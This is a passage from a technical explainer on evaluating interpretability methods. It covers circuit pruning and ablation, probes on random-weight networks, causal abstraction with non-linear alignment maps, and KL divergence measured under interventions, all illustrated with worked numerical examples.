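In circuits for sensible tasks, some nodes changed roles after pruning. One node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full network. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the network. In a circuit for choosing pronouns, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, while the same head in the full network focused on the name. The circuit worked without that focus because it kept only channels that respond strongly to names and barely to other words.

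The clearest failure involved a simplified version of IOI. Each sentence mentions two people and ends with a pronoun that should match the first. The search used only sentences with one male and one female, so a circuit could be right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The replication ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the loss target. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those sentences, so it could not have been following the opposite-gender rule.

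Minimising KL divergence on the same sentences would not reliably have prevented this, because both rules give the same answers there. Measuring the divergence on same-gender sentences would have revealed the problem. If the network gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 and a circuit gives it 0.05, the divergence is 1.95 nats.

The replication used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation. Its author suspects that mean ablation would have produced more faithful circuits, including one of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun, and sees the results as evidence against the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained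 individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Ablating random subsets

One commenter on the replication suggested that the search is the cause. In a large network, it can choose nodes to ablate whose effects cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The commenter therefore recommended ablating many subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, instead of always ablating all of them. If those nodes don't matter, ablating any subset should leave the output unchanged.

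Suppose a circuit leaves out two nodes, one that adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" and one that subtracts 3. Removing both does not change the output, so complete ablation reveals no error. Removing each with probability 1/2 leaves exactly one in half the runs, which shifts the log-odds by 3. If the network gave "yes" and "no" equal probability, the average divergence is then 0.43 nats.

An adversary would look for the subset that does the most damage. The commenter warns that an adversary who can choose a different subset for each prompt can break even faithful circuits by exploiting random noise. The commenter's method requires the adversary to choose one rule for a whole batch of prompts.

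Random ablation would not help choose between the circuits from A and B. Keeping or removing B makes no difference as long as A is present, so the circuit from A passes every such test.

### What methods find in untrained networks

An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method finds the same kind of explanation in it as in a trained network, the explanation is weak evidence of what training produced.

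*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes. In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT, and they did better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained network did significantly better than the random copies at predicting sentiment, and only the middle layers did significantly better at predicting parts of speech.

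Probes can succeed on random networks because a random layer scrambles information about the input without destroying all of it. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance, and activations from layers with random weights still explained about 38%. The last layers of the trained network did significantly better than that, so training had added something, but much less than it would seem to have added if the probes were compared with guessing.

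Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs recover apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

These controls are less informative about a readout fitted to a network's own outputs. An untrained network also turns inputs into outputs, so a readout that closely matches those outputs is a good surrogate of that network. The controls become relevant when a researcher assigns meanings to the readout's units, such as "this unit detects names", because the same method might find equally convincing meanings in an untrained network.

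### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm by intervening on both. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, records some of its activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. The researcher does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which they agree.

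A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually fit an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then assign some of these coordinates to each variable. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that at each layer every possible answer can be produced by some activation, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. In outline, if each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them. The map can then encode whatever the algorithm requires and produce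 new activations that lead to the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested some networks that could not solve the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI, for which the proposed algorithm checks the order in which the two names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained networks of every size. For the largest network, the accuracy of a linear map rose as the network improved at the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

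The non-linear maps had partly memorised the data. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore a stricter safeguard than testing on new sentences with familiar names.

Penalizing the map's parameters, as AIC or BIC would, does not solve the problem, because with enough interventions a perfect non-linear map still scores better than an imperfect linear one. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

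### Measuring KL divergence under interventions

The main remedy for ties between surrogates with the same outputs is to include interventions on internal activations among the queries. The researcher then minimises

average of KL(p(y|x, i) ‖ q(y|x, i)),

where the average runs over inputs x and interventions i, including "no intervention". The surrogate must predict the network's output both in normal operation and after someone changes an activation.

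In the network with units A and B, suppose the input is on half the time and the researcher makes five queries equally often: no intervention, A forced on, A forced off, B forced on, and B forced off. Intervening on a unit outside a circuit does not change the circuit's output. The table gives the average divergence in nats.

| Circuit | Normal operation only | All five queries |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.35 |
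| B only | 0 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 1.23 |

The circuit from A is wrong in two situations. If the input is off and the researcher forces B on, the network switches to "yes" but the circuit does not. If the input is on and the researcher forces A off, the circuit switches to "no" but the network still outputs "yes" because of B. The circuit with both units now scores best as long as the penalty per unit is below 0.35 nats.

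Interventions can also reveal that a sparse readout uses a unit the network does not. Suppose two units, s and t, always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and the network's log-odds of "yes" are 2s. A readout from t can match the network perfectly even though the network never uses t. If the researcher reverses the sign of t alone, the network's answer stays the same but the readout's changes, and the divergence between them rises from 0 to 1.52 nats. For a readout from both units, J has no inverse unless interventions move the units separately.

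AIC and TIC apply to these queries as they do to ordinary ones. The researcher fits the surrogate to randomly drawn pairs of an input and an intervention, and K includes the variation between interventions. But the best surrogate depends on which interventions the researcher chooses and how often each occurs, as well as on the input distribution.

Gao and colleagues use a version of this approach to train a weight-sparse model as a surrogate of an existing dense one. Fitted functions called bridges translate activations between the two models at each layer. During training, they run one model up to some layer, translate its activations, run the other model from there, and minimise the KL divergence from the dense model's output to the combined run's output. A four-layer transformer has eight places to switch between the models and 256 ways to combine their parts, but they use only the combinations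 with a single switch. In early tests, they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with the other kind of mark rose steeply. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect.

### What interchange interventions add

Forcing a unit to an arbitrary value may show only how the network behaves in a state it never reaches. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because every inserted value comes from a real run. In the example above, forcing B on when the input is off is an interchange intervention, since B is on when the input is on. The resulting combination of values may still never occur in a real run.

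These new combinations are also useful because the merged interpretations of the XOR network disagreed only about pairs of signals that no ordinary input produces. A researcher can create such a pair by taking the two signals from different runs, then see what the next unit does.

Interchange interventions can also test what an activation means. If two activations are equivalent under an explanation, exchanging them should not affect the network's performance. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires this, and also requires that any part that is irrelevant under the explanation can take its value from any other input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet these requirements, and that replacing activations with averages is a weaker test.

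The result of exchanging activations depends on which prompts are paired. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the network must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so exchanging activations between them could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing activations with their average values did reveal it, because this removes information that the two prompts share.

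### Why ties can remain

Méloux and colleagues found 159 placements for two formulas, all with perfect IIA, so interchange interventions did not distinguish between them. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 formulas fitted perfectly, with 12 placements in total. Two units could each serve as the variable "at least one input is on".

KL divergence might break some of these ties, because IIA checks only the final answer. But neither measure detects what a formula leaves out if the interventions cover only the variables it names. For example, forcing A on and off would expose the circuit that omits A only if the researcher also required that circuit to predict the result. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions causally.

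If several surrogates match the network exactly on the existing queries, adding queries can only remove some of them from the tie. When all the candidates are wrong, new queries can reverse a ranking or create a new tie, and so can a change in the input distribution.

A researcher also has to find the interventions that matter. Forcing A and B on and off was enough in the example because it had only two units. A large network may have a backup pathway that activates only on certain inputs, or only after several components fail together. Switching each of 100 components on or off independently gives about 10³⁰ combinations, so a researcher can test only a tiny fraction.

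When explanations remain tied, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A researcher who had seen only the outputs of the network with A and B could correctly report that either unit is sufficient, but would not have enough evidence to say that the network uses A.
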